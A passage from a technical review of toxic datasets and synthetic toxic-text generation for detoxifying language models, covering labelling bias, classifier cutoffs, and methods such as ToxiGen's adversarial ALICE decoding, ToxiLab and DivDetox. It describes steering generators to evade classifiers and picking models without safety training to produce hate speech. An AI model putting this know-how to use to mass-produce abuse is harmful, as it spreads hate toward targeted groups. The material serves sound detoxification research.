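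The contrast with the toxic model also unintentionally shifted the text's political leaning. A classifier labelled 51% of the plain GPT-2 XL text as left-leaning and 23% as right-leaning, compared with 45% and 30% of the distilled text. Lu and colleagues welcome this as a more balanced result. It also means that the score picks up differences between hate speech and ordinary text other than toxicity. Every model trained on the distilled text inherits these differences, so an unrepresentative toxic set is a bigger problem here than in the other methods.

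Models that already have safety training may not benefit. On the chat version of LLaMA-2, UniDetox at the lower learning rate raised toxicity probability from 0.39 to 0.44 on the groups in the training data and reduced MMLU accuracy from 43.4% to 34.6%. The higher learning rate reduced toxicity probability on the unseen groups from 0.26 to 0.13, but left MMLU accuracy at 36.3%. Fine-tuning on text generated by GPT-2 XL, which had no safety training, may have erased some of what the chat model had learned.

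## Choosing toxic examples from human writing

Developers who need toxic text usually start with public datasets that people have written or labelled, and the same few recur throughout the research. Researchers made some of them to train or test classifiers, and faults that are tolerable in a classifier can do more harm when they shape what a language model will write.

### Rated comments and invented hate speech

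Civil Comments is the largest of these datasets. According to *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (2023), it consists of comments posted on independent English-language news sites between 2015 and 2017. The company that hosted the comments closed in 2017 and released its archive. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues published a version with 1,804,875 comments in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019). Crowd workers had rated each comment "Very Toxic", "Toxic", "Hard to Say" or "Not Toxic".

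*A benchmark for toxic comment classification on Civil Comments dataset* (2023) reports that ten people rated each comment in Civil Comments, and more than 100 rated some of them. The published score is the fraction of raters who found the comment toxic, so a score of 0.7 means that about seven in ten did, unlike a 0.7 from Perspective API. About 8% of the comments count as toxic. In a slightly larger release of two million comments, that would be about 160,000, which matches the size of the toxic set used to train the DExperts anti-expert.

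Annotators wrote all the text in Dynamically Generated Hate Speech rather than copying it from the web. In *Learning from the Worst*, Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020) asked 20 trained annotators to invent posts that a hate-speech classifier would mislabel. The annotators typed a post, saw the classifier's prediction and adjusted their next attempt. After each round, the researchers retrained the classifier on the new posts, and the annotators tried to write posts that the new version would mislabel. Four rounds produced 41,255 entries, 54% of them hateful.

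From the second round on, half the entries were minimal edits that turned a hateful post into a harmless one or the reverse, for example by redirecting an attack from an ethnic group to the local council. The two versions share their style and most of their words, so they differ mainly in whether they are harmful.

The first classifier was trained on 468,928 entries from 11 earlier datasets, yet it misclassified 54.7% of the posts written to test it. For the last classifier, the error rate was 27.7%. Across the rounds, the classifiers missed 46% of the veiled hostility but only 18% of the threats, which suggests that implicit abuse is much harder to detect with automatic scoring.

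However, of the 15,065 hateful entries with a recorded type, 66% are explicit attacks on a group and only 4% are threats, so a method that averages over this forget set would do little to unlearn threats. The entries also reflect the habits of their twenty writers, some of whom filled in templates, changing only the name of the group, until the researchers banned the practice. When the researchers tested a classifier on posts by annotators whose work was not in its training data, its performance dropped substantially.

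Lu and colleagues report training the toxic model behind UniDetox on 25,150 of these entries. But Vidgen and colleagues count only 22,262 hateful entries in the whole dataset, so the larger figure probably includes harmless entries or counts some entries more than once. If the training data included harmless edits, the toxic model learned partly from text that people had written as the opposite of hate speech, which would have weakened the contrast.

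### Paired examples

For ParaDetox, people rewrote toxic sentences to remove the abuse while keeping the meaning. The minimal edits in Dynamically Generated Hate Speech instead change the meaning and leave most of the wording intact. ParaDetox's kind of rewriting does little for a sentence whose whole point is that some group is inferior, because a polite version would still be hateful.

PKU-SafeRLHF pairs questions with harmful and safe answers, so it fits preference training directly. Only part of it is human writing. In *PKU-SafeRLHF*, Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024) wrote safety guidelines and example prompts, and language models then generated nearly 78% of the 44,600 prompts and all of the answers. For each prompt, a model based on Llama wrote one answer at its default settings and ten more at a higher temperature, which makes word choice more random. Ji and colleagues filtered out garbled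 answers and kept ones that differed from one another.

A team of 28 people, assisted by an AI system, then labelled 265,000 question-and-answer pairs for 19 categories of harm and three levels of severity. The dataset also has 166,800 comparisons between two answers to the same question. Some of these rank the answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. Separate rankings matter because a refusal may be harmless but useless, which a single ranking would not show.

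Both answers in a comparison may be harmful. A developer who takes the less harmful one as the preferred answer, without checking its own safety label, could train the model to give harmful answers.

Ji and colleagues found that a Llama-2 model trained on the separate rankings beat the model it started from on harmlessness in 94.0% of comparisons, against 88.6% for one trained on the single ranking. They used a different training algorithm for each, so the rankings may account for only part of the difference.

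### Where to set the threshold

To turn scored text into training data, a developer chooses two cutoffs. Texts that score above the upper cutoff go into the toxic set, texts below the lower cutoff go into the acceptable set, and the developer usually discards the rest. Ilharco and colleagues set the cutoffs for Civil Comments at 0.8 and 0.2. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, discarded only the comments that 10–50% of the raters called toxic.

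An invented example shows what the upper cutoff does. Suppose a site has 1,000 crude insults that 95% of readers would call toxic, 1,000 veiled insults that 60% would, and 10,000 heated but harmless comments that 20% would. Ten randomly chosen people rate each comment. The table gives the expected number of comments that each cutoff selects as toxic:

| Raters who must call the comment toxic | Crude insults | Veiled insults | Harmless comments | Harmless share of the set |
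|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 9 of 10 | 914 | 46 | 0 | 0% |
| At least 5 of 10 | 1,000 | 834 | 328 | 15% |
| At least 3 of 10 | 1,000 | 988 | 3,222 | 62% |

The strictest cutoff selects almost no harmless text, but 95% of what it selects is crude. A model that unlearned this set might stop swearing but still produce veiled insults. The loosest cutoff catches nearly all the abuse, but most of what it selects is harmless, because harmless comments are so common that even a modest error rate lets in more of them than abusive ones. More raters per comment would reduce random errors but would not help with veiled insults that most readers overlook.

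The best cutoff depends on the method. Training a toxic copy of a model can still work when some labels are wrong, so it can use a lower cutoff than preference training. If a dataset records the type of abuse, as Dynamically Generated Hate Speech mostly does, a developer can draw a fixed number of examples of each type instead of relying on one score.

Classifier scores have the same trade-off, and a classifier may also not be designed to detect the harm in question. On the PKU-SafeRLHF pairs, Perspective API flagged only 11% of the unsafe pairs and 5% of the safe ones. Llama Guard 2, a classifier made for conversations with language models, flagged 87% of the unsafe pairs and 11% of the safe ones. Much of the harm in this dataset, such as help with economic crime, can be written without rude words, so lowering the threshold for a toxicity score is a poor way to collect hazardous knowledge.

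### How bias enters the labels

In Civil Comments, 8% of all comments are toxic, compared with 28% of those that mention gay or lesbian people. Xu and colleagues give two explanations for such gaps. Many toxic comments attack minorities, so abusive text often mentions these groups. And raters who are unfamiliar with African-American English often mistake it for abuse.

The first explanation is enough to cause problems even if every label is correct. If the 8% and 28% rates held across the whole dataset, mentions of gay or lesbian people would be about 4.6 times as common in toxic comments as in non-toxic ones. This difference would not cancel out even with a matched expert and anti-expert. At the strength of 2 used in DExperts, and ignoring context, the subtraction would make such a mention about 21 times less likely.

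Jigsaw tried to correct the imbalance in Perspective API by adding harmless comments about the affected groups to its training data. Borkan and colleagues compared the first version with the sixth on simple test sentences. They measured how often a harmless sentence containing a given identity term scored lower than a toxic sentence from the rest of the test set. The figure for "homosexual" rose from 0.43, below the 0.5 expected by chance, to 0.91. On real comments, the gain was mostly limited to short ones, which Jigsaw had targeted, and scores did not improve for comments about Black or Asian people, for whom it had added no data. The same remedy should work for a forget set, since a developer can add harmless mentions of each group to the retain set until the proportions match.

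Dialect bias is harder to correct this way, because the labels themselves may be wrong. One approach is to ask different raters. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022) collected 382,500 new ratings of 25,500 Civil Comments, about 15 per comment, to study how a rater's identity affects the label. Two thirds of the comments mention either African Americans or LGBTQ people. The researchers published every individual rating, so developers can see where raters disagree before averaging their ratings.

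In their 2026 review of 241 papers on Perspective API, Hartmann and colleagues report that the tool still disproportionately flags African-American English, LGBTQ content and slurs reclaimed by the groups they target. It also misses much of the implicit hate against marginalised groups. A toxic dataset selected by its scores would therefore include some harmless speech by minorities and omit some of the hatred directed at them. Jigsaw did not document who labelled the training data, so outsiders can measure these errors but can't trace their cause.

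Perspective's errors also vary by language. In a study by Nogara and colleagues (2025), cited by Hartmann and colleagues, it rated German text as more toxic than comparable text in other languages. Ghosh and colleagues (2021) found that an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10, while the same insult in English scored 0.97. A developer who applied a cutoff of 0.5 to all three languages would collect too much harmless German and miss the Hindi insult. Both studies tested only the classifier, so they don't show how much these errors would harm a model detoxified with its scores.

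### What biased labels do to a model

In 2021, two teams measured the effects of detoxifying a model with such labels. Xu and colleagues detoxified GPT-2 Medium with four methods that all relied on Civil Comments. The first trains the model further on non-toxic comments. The second, PPLM, uses a toxicity classifier to adjust the model's activations during generation. The third, GeDi, combines the model's predictions with those of a smaller model. The fourth generates ten continuations and keeps the least toxic. The researchers tested these methods on harmless tweets in African-American English, their equivalents in what the researchers call White-Aligned English, and harmless tweets that mention minorities.

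With PPLM, perplexity rose by a factor of 2.1 on the White-Aligned tweets and 4.3 on the tweets that mention minorities. Before detoxification, GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on African-American English as on White-Aligned English. Strong detoxification with GeDi raised that ratio to almost 400. A model detoxified that strongly is probably useless in any dialect, but the gap widened steadily as detoxification got stronger.

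Crowd workers then compared the four methods' continuations of 50 prompts in each dialect with those of the original GPT-2. All four methods reduced toxicity, but writing quality fell more on the African-American English prompts. Workers preferred GeDi's output for staying on topic only half as often on these prompts as on the others.

Xu and colleagues blame the data because the same pattern appeared with several methods. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it directly by repeating the experiment with corrected labels. Some of the general loss of quality may also come from training on news comments and testing on tweets.

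In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) removed documents from C4, a large web corpus, if Perspective scored them above a chosen threshold. They then trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on the remaining documents.

| Limit | Documents kept | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100% | 0.87 | 0.44 |
| 0.2 | 85% | 0.63 | 0.28 |
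| 0.1 | 57% | 0.56 | 0.20 |
| 0.05 | 22% | 0.41 | 0.17 |

Only about 0.6% of C4 documents score 0.5 or more, the usual cutoff for toxicity, so even the mildest filter removed roughly 24 documents below the cutoff for every one at or above it. Hartmann and colleagues note that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of an input. If that was already true in 2021, its scores for long web pages were based only on their openings.

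With the strictest filter, the model predicted ordinary web text about as poorly as an unfiltered model less than a third of its size. Before filtering, the model predicted text about male and female actors equally well, but afterwards it did worse on text about female actors. Its predictions also worsened more for text about marginalised ethnic groups than for text about European Americans, and more for African-American English than for White-Aligned English.

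Welbl and colleagues then had at least three people rate each of 300 continuations per model. On average, people agreed with Perspective that the filtered models were less toxic. But among continuations that Perspective scored above 0.75, people judged most of those from strongly detoxified models not to be toxic. With the strictest training filter, 30% of the continuations scoring above 0.5 contained the word "gay". Reducing the toxicity score further might have taught the model to avoid the subject.

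Human raters also differed from Perspective on dialect. After the strictest filtering, Perspective still gave the model a higher toxicity probability on prompts in African-American English (0.22) than on White-Aligned ones (0.14). Human raters gave average scores of 0.02 and 0.04, respectively, a difference well within the margin of error for 100 samples each.

### Repeating the work without Perspective

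Perspective API is due to shut down. Jigsaw stopped accepting requests for access or larger quotas after February and offers no help with moving to another service.

Hartmann and colleagues have archived scores for 77 existing datasets. Researchers can use them to repeat an old selection, such as all comments above 0.8, if they can still obtain the texts, since the archive holds only identifiers and scores. The archive can't be used to evaluate a new detoxified model, because the model's continuations haven't been scored. To compare a new method with an old one, a team will have to regenerate the output of both and score it with the same classifier. Even a new version of Perspective changed the ranking of 37 models in HELM, a widely used set of benchmarks.

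Detoxify, the most common open substitute for Perspective, is free to run and won't disappear, but its developers trained it on data from Jigsaw's three public competitions, one of which used Civil Comments. Ilharco and colleagues selected toxic comments from Civil Comments and graded the result with Detoxify, so the same raters' judgments may have influenced both steps. Detoxify also covers only seven languages, while Perspective covers 18.

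Llama Guard and similar classifiers let developers define what counts as harmful in a written policy. Developers can then match the policy more closely to the harm they want to remove, but two teams with different policies measure different things. Hartmann and colleagues recommend human labels where possible, or open classifiers with a fixed version and a published policy. A developer building a forget set would also need to record the cutoffs used to select examples.

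## Generating toxic text with language models

Datasets of human-written text contain too little of some kinds of abuse, such as threats, and veiled hate is hard to find by keyword search because it contains no swear words. A language model can write thousands of examples of whatever kind a developer asks for, along with harmless sentences on the same subject. But it may repeat itself, or write something harmless when asked for abuse, so someone still has to check the output. Models with safety training usually refuse such requests, so researchers have used models that don't refuse.

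### A generator against a classifier

Lu and colleagues tested UniDetox on prompts from ToxiGen, a dataset written by a language model. Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022) built it by having OpenAI's GPT-3 generate 274,186 short statements about 13 minority groups, half meant to be toxic and half harmless. Each group has roughly equal numbers of both, so a mention of Muslims, for example, does not by itself suggest toxicity, whereas it might in comments collected from the web. The researchers wanted the hate to be implicit, and 98.2% of the statements contained no words from a list of offensive terms.

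For most of the dataset, they showed GPT-3 a few example sentences about a group and let it write another of the same kind. For a small part, they added an opponent. In this method, called ALICE, a toxicity classifier scores the text at every step while GPT-3 is writing it. The software keeps several candidate sentences at once and prefers next tokens $w$ with a high score

$$\text{score}(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}\log p_{\text{GPT-3}}(w \mid \text{text so far}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\log p_{\text{classifier}}(\text{wanted label} \mid \text{text so far},\, w)$$

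When the examples are toxic, the target label is "harmless", and the search looks for sentences that GPT-3 rates as likely additions to a list of hateful ones but that the classifier labels harmless. When the examples are harmless, the target label is "toxic", and the search looks for harmless sentences that the classifier wrongly labels toxic.

Suppose GPT-3, given toxic examples, assigns one continuation a probability of 0.02 and another 0.01. The classifier gives the first a 10% chance of being harmless and the second a 90% chance. With equal weights, the ranking depends on the product of the two numbers, so the second continuation ranks higher, with 0.009 against 0.002. It may rank higher because its hate is well hidden or because it contains no hate, and the score doesn't show which.

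Human ratings suggest that steering GPT-3 with ALICE's classifier can make its statements either more or less toxic. Hartvigsen and colleagues took 62 toxic prompts and generated one statement from each with ALICE and one without. Raters judged 67.7% of the ordinary statements toxic but only 40.3% of those from ALICE, so the classifier had often steered GPT-3 away from hate altogether. A larger sample of 8,960 statements showed the opposite: raters judged 66.9% of the statements labeled toxic to be toxic when ALICE was used, and 57.9% when it was not. The larger sample did not use the same prompts for both methods, which may explain the conflict. In both samples, many of the toxic labels were wrong.

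ALICE produced only 14,174 of the statements, about 5%, so the figure for ordinary generation matters more. If the larger sample represents the whole dataset, more than 50,000 of the roughly 137,000 statements labelled toxic are harmless or ambiguous. Hartvigsen and colleagues built ToxiGen to train classifiers, but in a forget set those statements would train a model to avoid harmless remarks about minorities. The dataset also includes scores from a classifier that the researchers trained on the human ratings, and developers should probably select examples by these scores rather than by the original labels.

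The adversarial method, ALICE, produced harder examples for HateBERT, the classifier it was run against. In the larger sample, HateBERT missed 59% of the ALICE statements that people considered toxic, compared with 27% of the ordinary ones. But the harder examples were not clearly better training data. Hartvigsen and colleagues measured AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random toxic text above a random harmless one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. On Dynamically Generated Hate Speech, HateBERT's AUC rose from 0.47 to 0.54 after training on ALICE text and to 0.59 after training on the same amount of ordinary ToxiGen text. Training on both raised it to 0.66, though that set was twice as large. ALICE text sometimes had a slight advantage on other datasets and with another classifier.

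ToxiGen is still used, for instance as source material for the synthetic dataset in *CausalDetox*. *ToxiGAN* (Li, Fillies and Paschke, 2026) uses the adversarial idea in a different form. The large language model writes only neutral sentences, and small separate networks, first trained on real toxic posts, write the toxic ones. Their training alternates between making the toxic text differ in meaning from the neutral sentences and getting a classifier to label it as real.

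Li and colleagues tested generated text by adding it to half of the real data and training hate-speech classifiers on the mix. They averaged F1 scores over four datasets. F1 combines how much of the hateful text a classifier finds with how often the text it flags is hateful. For the classifier RoBERTa, F1 on hateful text was 46.4 out of 100 with half of the real data alone, 48.4 with ToxiGAN's text added and 48.8 with all of the real data. Adding text from GPT-4.1 instead lowered the score from 46.4 to 45.6. The differences are small, but GPT-4.1's text also lowered the score of a second classifier, BERT. Li and colleagues suspect that safety training makes such models write fluent but diluted abuse, which is then wrongly labeled toxic.

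### Open models as generators

A developer who wants to generate toxic text at scale may prefer a model with public weights, since it costs less to run and does not depend on a company's terms of use. *ToxiLab* (2024) compared six families of such models with GPT-4. When asked for hate speech, Mistral-7B and Vicuna-13B produced valid examples at least 85% of the time, Falcon at most 30%, and Llama 2 and Bloom at most 10%, while Gemma refused. All six succeeded at least half the time with hostile political content, so the failures with hate speech seem to come from safety training rather than a general lack of ability.

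Even Mistral and Vicuna wrote repetitive, formulaic text with less variety than GPT-4's. Much of it was also too blunt, which is a problem for a forget set because human datasets already contain many blunt insults.

The researchers then trained Mistral further on harmful examples and measured whether its output was more useful for training a small classifier. *ToxiLab* reports that further training consistently helped, but its figures are mixed. Training Mistral on hate speech alone lowered the classifier's F1 for hate from 0.608 to 0.590 at best. Training it on a mixture of hate, violence and sexual content raised F1 for hate to 0.672, above GPT-4's 0.628, and F1 for sexual content from 0.534 to 0.835. F1 for self-harm, which was not in the mixture, fell slightly, from 0.560 to 0.541, and reached 0.788 only after the researchers added examples written by a GPT model.

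Researchers can't rely on a generator to fill gaps in its training data. Longer training made Mistral repeat sentences word for word, and the model occasionally inserted random characters or became oddly polite. Outsiders can't easily check these results because the training and test data are proprietary. The tests measure how well a classifier detects abuse, which is only indirect evidence about detoxification.

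### Collecting toxic answers from the target model

*Detoxifying Large Language Models via the Diversity of Toxic Samples* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2025) presents DivDetox, a detoxification method that uses toxic examples generated by the target model itself. The reasoning is that models trained on different text learn different toxic behaviors, so a model's own output should be the best guide to what to remove.

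The method starts with ordinary text openings. The software prompts the target model to write a harmful continuation of each opening in each of eleven hazard categories from a list by the industry consortium MLCommons. The categories include violent crime, hate, self-harm, weapons of mass destruction, privacy breaches and dangerous professional advice, so DivDetox covers much more than abusive language. The model also continues each opening without any request for harm, and these continuations are candidates for the safe answer.

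The model does not always comply, so two classifiers check the output. Each answer's label is its Perspective score, plus 0.5 if Llama Guard 2 classifies it as unsafe. When the model was asked for harmful text, DivDetox keeps answers with labels of at least 0.5 as toxic and discards the rest. For example, if a requested continuation politely recommends a dangerous medical treatment, Perspective might score it at only 0.12 because it contains no rude words. If Llama Guard 2 classifies it as unsafe, its label rises to 0.62 and it goes into the toxic set. The safe set contains only continuations that were written without a request for harm and have labels of 0.1 or less.

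Zhao and colleagues say that using two classifiers reduces the errors of relying on one. It reduces missed abuse, since either classifier alone can put an answer in the toxic set. But this also means that a false alarm from either one can put a harmless answer there. With the false-alarm rates for PKU-SafeRLHF (11% and 5%), a rule that needs only one classifier to flag a pair would have flagged between 11% and 16% of the safe pairs. The strict limit for the safe set protects better against errors, because an answer must pass both classifiers to get in.

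The final training set is small, with 500 openings that each have seven toxic answers and one safe answer.

### Learning from several rejected answers

Where ordinary DPO uses a single rejected answer, DivDetox compares one safe answer $y^+$ with several toxic answers $y^-_1, \dots, y^-_m$ at once. For any answer $y$ to an opening $x$, let

$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

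with the same symbols as in the DPO loss and $\beta = 0.1$. Leaving out some extra weights, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{e^{r(y^+)}}{e^{r(y^+)} + \sum_{i=1}^{m} e^{r(y^-_i)}}$$

With one toxic answer, this is the DPO loss. (Zhao and colleagues print $r$ as one log-probability divided by the other, which would reward the model for making the safe answer less likely. This is presumably a misprint, since their own statement of the DPO loss uses the form given here.)

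At the start, every $r$ is zero. With seven toxic answers, the fraction is 1/8 and the loss is about 2.08. The loss falls when the safe answer gains on all seven together. How strongly training pushes down a particular toxic answer depends on that answer's share of the sum:

$$q_i = \frac{e^{r(y^-_i)}}{e^{r(y^+)} + \sum_{j} e^{r(y^-_j)}}$$

Suppose training has so far raised the safe answer's log-probability by 10, so its $r$ is 1. It has lowered the log-probabilities of six toxic answers by 30, which gives each an $r$ of −3, and left the seventh unchanged, with an $r$ of 0. The sum is $e^{1} + 6e^{-3} + e^{0}$, or about 4.02. The unchanged answer has a share of 0.25 and each of the other toxic answers about 0.012, so training now concentrates on the one kind of abuse it has not yet reduced. If the dataset had contained only one toxic answer for this opening, and that answer had been among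 the six, training would not have pushed against the seventh directly.

As in ordinary DPO, this makes wrong labels harmful. A harmless answer in the toxic set will probably receive most of the training pressure, because the model also has to produce similar text elsewhere, so the answer's probability falls more slowly.

Zhao and colleagues also multiply each toxic answer's $r$ by its label and give more weight to words that a small auxiliary network associates with toxicity. At the start of training, an answer labelled 1.4 counts more than twice as much as one labelled 0.6. The polite but dangerous medical advice therefore counts less than a crude insult that both classifiers flag, although the advice could do more harm.

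To protect fluency, DivDetox updates only one layer in each block of the network and adds a penalty for diverging from the original model. When Zhao and colleagues removed these restrictions for Pythia-1.4B, toxicity fell further but perplexity rose from 24.7 to 44.6.

### What the variety contributed

Zhao and colleagues tested on RealToxicityPrompts and on Anthropic-HH, a set of questions, many of them requests for harmful help. They sampled the usual 25 continuations of each prompt but only five answers to each question. The table gives results for Pythia-1.4B. All figures, including expected maximum toxicity, are on a scale from 0 to 100.

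| Training | Maximum toxicity, RealToxicityPrompts | Maximum toxicity, Anthropic-HH | Anthropic-HH questions with an unsafe answer, by Llama Guard 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.3 | 30.1 | 53.0 |
| Ordinary DPO | 17.1 | 12.8 | 48.1 |
| DivDetox | 9.6 | 6.1 | 42.7 |
| DivDetox with one rejected answer per input | 15.3 | 9.8 | 45.0 |
| DivDetox with one general request for toxic text | 9.9 | 9.7 | 45.2 |
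| DivDetox with data from four other models | 12.4–13.9 | 7.6–9.6 | 43.7–47.2 |

Having several rejected answers per input made the largest difference on RealToxicityPrompts, although one rejected answer still achieved 78% of the reduction. It is hard to tell why several answers helped, because the model given only one per input also saw one seventh as many toxic examples. Zhao and colleagues do not report a fair test of the loss, which would have split the same seven answers into seven ordinary preference pairs.

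Requests for specific categories made little difference on RealToxicityPrompts, where maximum toxicity was 9.6 with them and 9.9 without. They helped mainly on Anthropic-HH, which covers more kinds of harm. This fits the composition of the data. A single general request produced about 6,400 toxic answers, including only 240 about self-harm and 24 about weapons of mass destruction. The category requests produced about 14,100, including 1,440 about self-harm and 421 about weapons of mass destruction. Even so, hate, sexual content and sex-related crime made up just over 60% of the larger collection. Requesting every category does not ensure a balanced set if the model complies more readily with some requests than with others.

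On RealToxicityPrompts, data from other models achieved 83–89% of the toxicity reduction that the target model's own data did. Models from the same family had no clear advantage, as Pythia-6.9B's data gave 13.6 and Llama-3-8B's gave 12.9. Models therefore seem to share most of their toxic tendencies, which is consistent with UniDetox's success in detoxifying larger models with text from GPT-2 XL. A developer with a single target model would still do better to generate data from it, since fine-tuning Pythia-1.4B took 84 seconds on two consumer graphics cards.

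The two classifiers that selected the training data also scored these results, which makes the scores partly circular. Zhao and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o judge 5,000 answers from each model as safe or unsafe. The improvement remained, so it is not just an effect of using the same classifiers. For Pythia-1.4B, the unsafe share fell from 25.0% to 4.7% on RealToxicityPrompts and from 47.6% to 8.7% on Anthropic-HH. Ordinary DPO reduced it to 10.5% and 22.7%.

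DivDetox's advantage over DPO varies between models. On RealToxicityPrompts, GPT-4o classified 7.0% of Pythia-2.8B's continuations as unsafe with DivDetox and 7.1% with DPO. For Llama-3-8B, the shares were 4.0% and 19.8%. But for Llama-3-8B and Pythia-6.9B, DPO trained only small matrices added to the network, while DivDetox changed some of the network's own layers. This difference may explain some of the gap.

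The graders gave quite different results for Pythia-1.4B on Anthropic-HH. Maximum toxicity as measured by Perspective fell by 80%, yet Llama Guard 2 still flagged an unsafe answer to 42.7% of the questions. Perspective scores an answer without seeing the question and responds largely to abusive wording, so the model probably stopped being rude but often still gave harmful help. GPT-4o's figure of 8.7% is lower partly because it is a share of single answers, not of questions. With five answers per question, 8.7% unsafe answers could affect at most 43.5% of the questions, so the two graders could agree only if nearly every unsafe answer belonged to a different question. GPT-4o therefore probably judged fewer answers unsafe than Llama Guard 2 did.

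Meta's safety training was slightly better than DivDetox at preventing unsafe answers. According to Llama Guard 2, the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3-8B gave an unsafe answer to 37.8% of the questions, compared with 39.6% for the base model after DivDetox. Applying DivDetox to the instruction-tuned version reduced the figure to 33.3%, so the two methods can be combined.

The loss of general capability appears small. Llama-3-8B's MMLU score fell from 66.3% to 65.9%. The Pythia models' scores also hardly changed, but they were already close to random guessing.

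### Does a narrow vocabulary explain poor results?

Experiments by Pletenev and colleagues support a more pessimistic view of generated toxic text. The researchers used Llama 3, Qwen3 and Cogito models to write toxic versions of neutral sentences from ParaDetox and of negative film reviews. They then trained BART, an older and smaller language model, to turn each toxic version back into its source, and tested it on toxic sentences written by people.

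Three scores measure the quality of the rewrites. Style is the share that are no longer toxic, similarity measures how well they keep the original meaning, and fluency measures the quality of the language. The joint score combines all three and is close to their product. "Distinct insults" is the number of different toxic terms in the training data.

| Source of toxic training text | Distinct insults | Style | Similarity | Fluency | Joint score |
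|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (ParaDetox) | 390 | 0.889 | 0.634 | 0.865 | 0.481 |
| **From ParaDetox sentences** | | | | | |
| Llama 3 8B | 342 | 0.827 | 0.620 | 0.854 | 0.434 |
| Llama 3 72B | 293 | 0.850 | 0.634 | 0.844 | 0.451 |
| Qwen3 8B | 320 | 0.794 | 0.645 | 0.847 | 0.428 |
| Qwen3 32B | 367 | 0.863 | 0.623 | 0.854 | 0.455 |
| Cogito 8B | 310 | 0.868 | 0.619 | 0.862 | 0.459 |
| **From film reviews** | | | | | |
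| Llama 3 8B | 353 | 0.864 | 0.481 | 0.764 | 0.322 |
| Llama 3 72B | 326 | 0.826 | 0.559 | 0.794 | 0.362 |
| Qwen3 8B | 363 | 0.812 | 0.544 | 0.800 | 0.349 |
| Qwen3 32B | 386 | 0.868 | 0.490 | 0.787 | 0.338 |
| Cogito 8B | 371 | 0.875 | 0.472 | 0.801 | 0.334 |

Pletenev and colleagues attribute the synthetic sets' lower scores to their narrow vocabulary, because the human data contains more distinct insults than any synthetic set and produced the best rewriter. This is plausible, since generated text tends to be less varied. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025), a study of fine-tuning on synthetic data, found that models wrote answers about three times as long as people's, but their vocabulary grew much more slowly as the amount of text increased.

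The number of distinct insults does not predict which synthetic set works best. Among the five sets made from ParaDetox sentences, Cogito's has the second-fewest distinct insults and the highest joint score. Across these five sets, the correlation between insult count and joint score is about −0.05. Most of the film-review sets contain more distinct insults than the ParaDetox sets, but all of them score lower. Qwen3 32B's film-review set has 386, nearly as many as the human data, but its joint score is only 0.338.

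Pletenev and colleagues also point to repetition, since a model can produce many different insults and still use one of them most of the time. They list the five most common toxic terms in the human data and in the data from two of the generators. The top term accounts for 42% of the uses of these five terms in the human data, 41% in Llama 3 8B's data and 56% in Qwen3 32B's. By this measure, Llama's text was no more repetitive than the human text. Qwen's data still produced the better rewriter with both kinds of source sentence, so repetition of the most common term does not predict the ranking either.

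The film-review results have a simpler explanation. Rewriters trained on these sets removed toxicity about as well as those trained on synthetic text from ParaDetox sentences, but similarity fell from 0.619–0.645 to 0.472–0.559, and fluency dropped less. Pletenev and colleagues note that adding abuse to an already negative sentence often changes its meaning. A rewriter trained on such pairs learns to change the meaning as well as remove the abuse. Film reviews also differ in subject and style from the test comments, which may have reduced the similarity score further.

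Vocabulary may still explain part of the smaller loss with ParaDetox sentences. With these sentences, similarity stayed close to the score with human data and style fell most, so the rewriters left more abuse in place. Their output on the test set still contained 36 to 45 distinct insults, compared with 34 for the rewriter trained on human data. However, that rewriter also had the advantage of training on toxic text from the same dataset as the test. Researchers could isolate the effect of vocabulary by removing the rarer insults from the human data, keeping its size the same and training again, but Pletenev and colleagues did not do this.

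They also had GPT-4.1 compare the rewrites side by side. Excluding ties, it chose those from the system trained on human data in 51–62% of cases. At the low end of that range, the best synthetic data was practically as good as the human data.

The purpose of the data may help explain why these results differ from those of DivDetox. BART had to recognise abuse written by people, whose insults a language model may rarely use. In DivDetox, the target model had to stop producing its own abuse, and sampling from that model shows which words it tends to choose. Generated text is therefore better suited to changing what a model writes than to preparing a system for what people write. A developer who also wants the target to resist hostile users would probably need some human examples, since users will supply openings that no model would write.

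It is important to check meaning in both cases. A developer who generates toxic and neutral pairs could use a similarity model to discard pairs whose two texts differ in meaning. This check alone would probably have removed many of the worst film-review pairs, regardless of the insults they contained.

### Storing and releasing toxic data

Machine-generated abuse can distress people in the same way as human-written abuse. For 90.5% of the statements checked in the ToxiGen study, most raters thought a human had written them, and harmfulness ratings were similar whether raters imagined a human or an AI as the author. *Handling and Presenting Harmful Text in NLP Research* (Kirk, Birhane and colleagues, 2022) identifies three groups at risk: the people whom the text describes, those who work with it and those who read about it. Annotators and researchers who read such material repeatedly can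 suffer vicarious trauma.

Kirk and colleagues recommend briefing staff before they begin, checking on them regularly and providing psychological support. They also suggest ways to reduce exposure. For example, a team can write and debug its code using harmless placeholder text, and load the toxic data only when training begins. This suits unlearning because most of the code works the same way whatever the forget set contains.

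When a model generates toxic text, people don't have to write it or search for it, but they still have to check it. Hartvigsen and colleagues needed human ratings of nearly 10,000 statements to find out how many of their toxic labels were wrong. Zhao and colleagues filtered their training data with classifiers, which spares annotators but leaves the number of wrong labels unknown. Checking a random sample by hand is a reasonable compromise, because it gives an estimate of the error rate without anyone reading the whole dataset. If raters reject 10% of 400 randomly chosen examples, the true error rate is probably between about 7% and 13%.

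Hartvigsen and colleagues published ToxiGen with its code and prompts, while acknowledging that others could use the methods to spread hate speech. They argue that researchers can't improve classifiers without studying the text that classifiers mislabel. Li and colleagues, by contrast, plan to release ToxiGAN only under a research licence, and *ToxiLab* describes restricting access to its fine-tuned models. Such restrictions hinder misuse but also make it harder for other researchers to find faulty labels.

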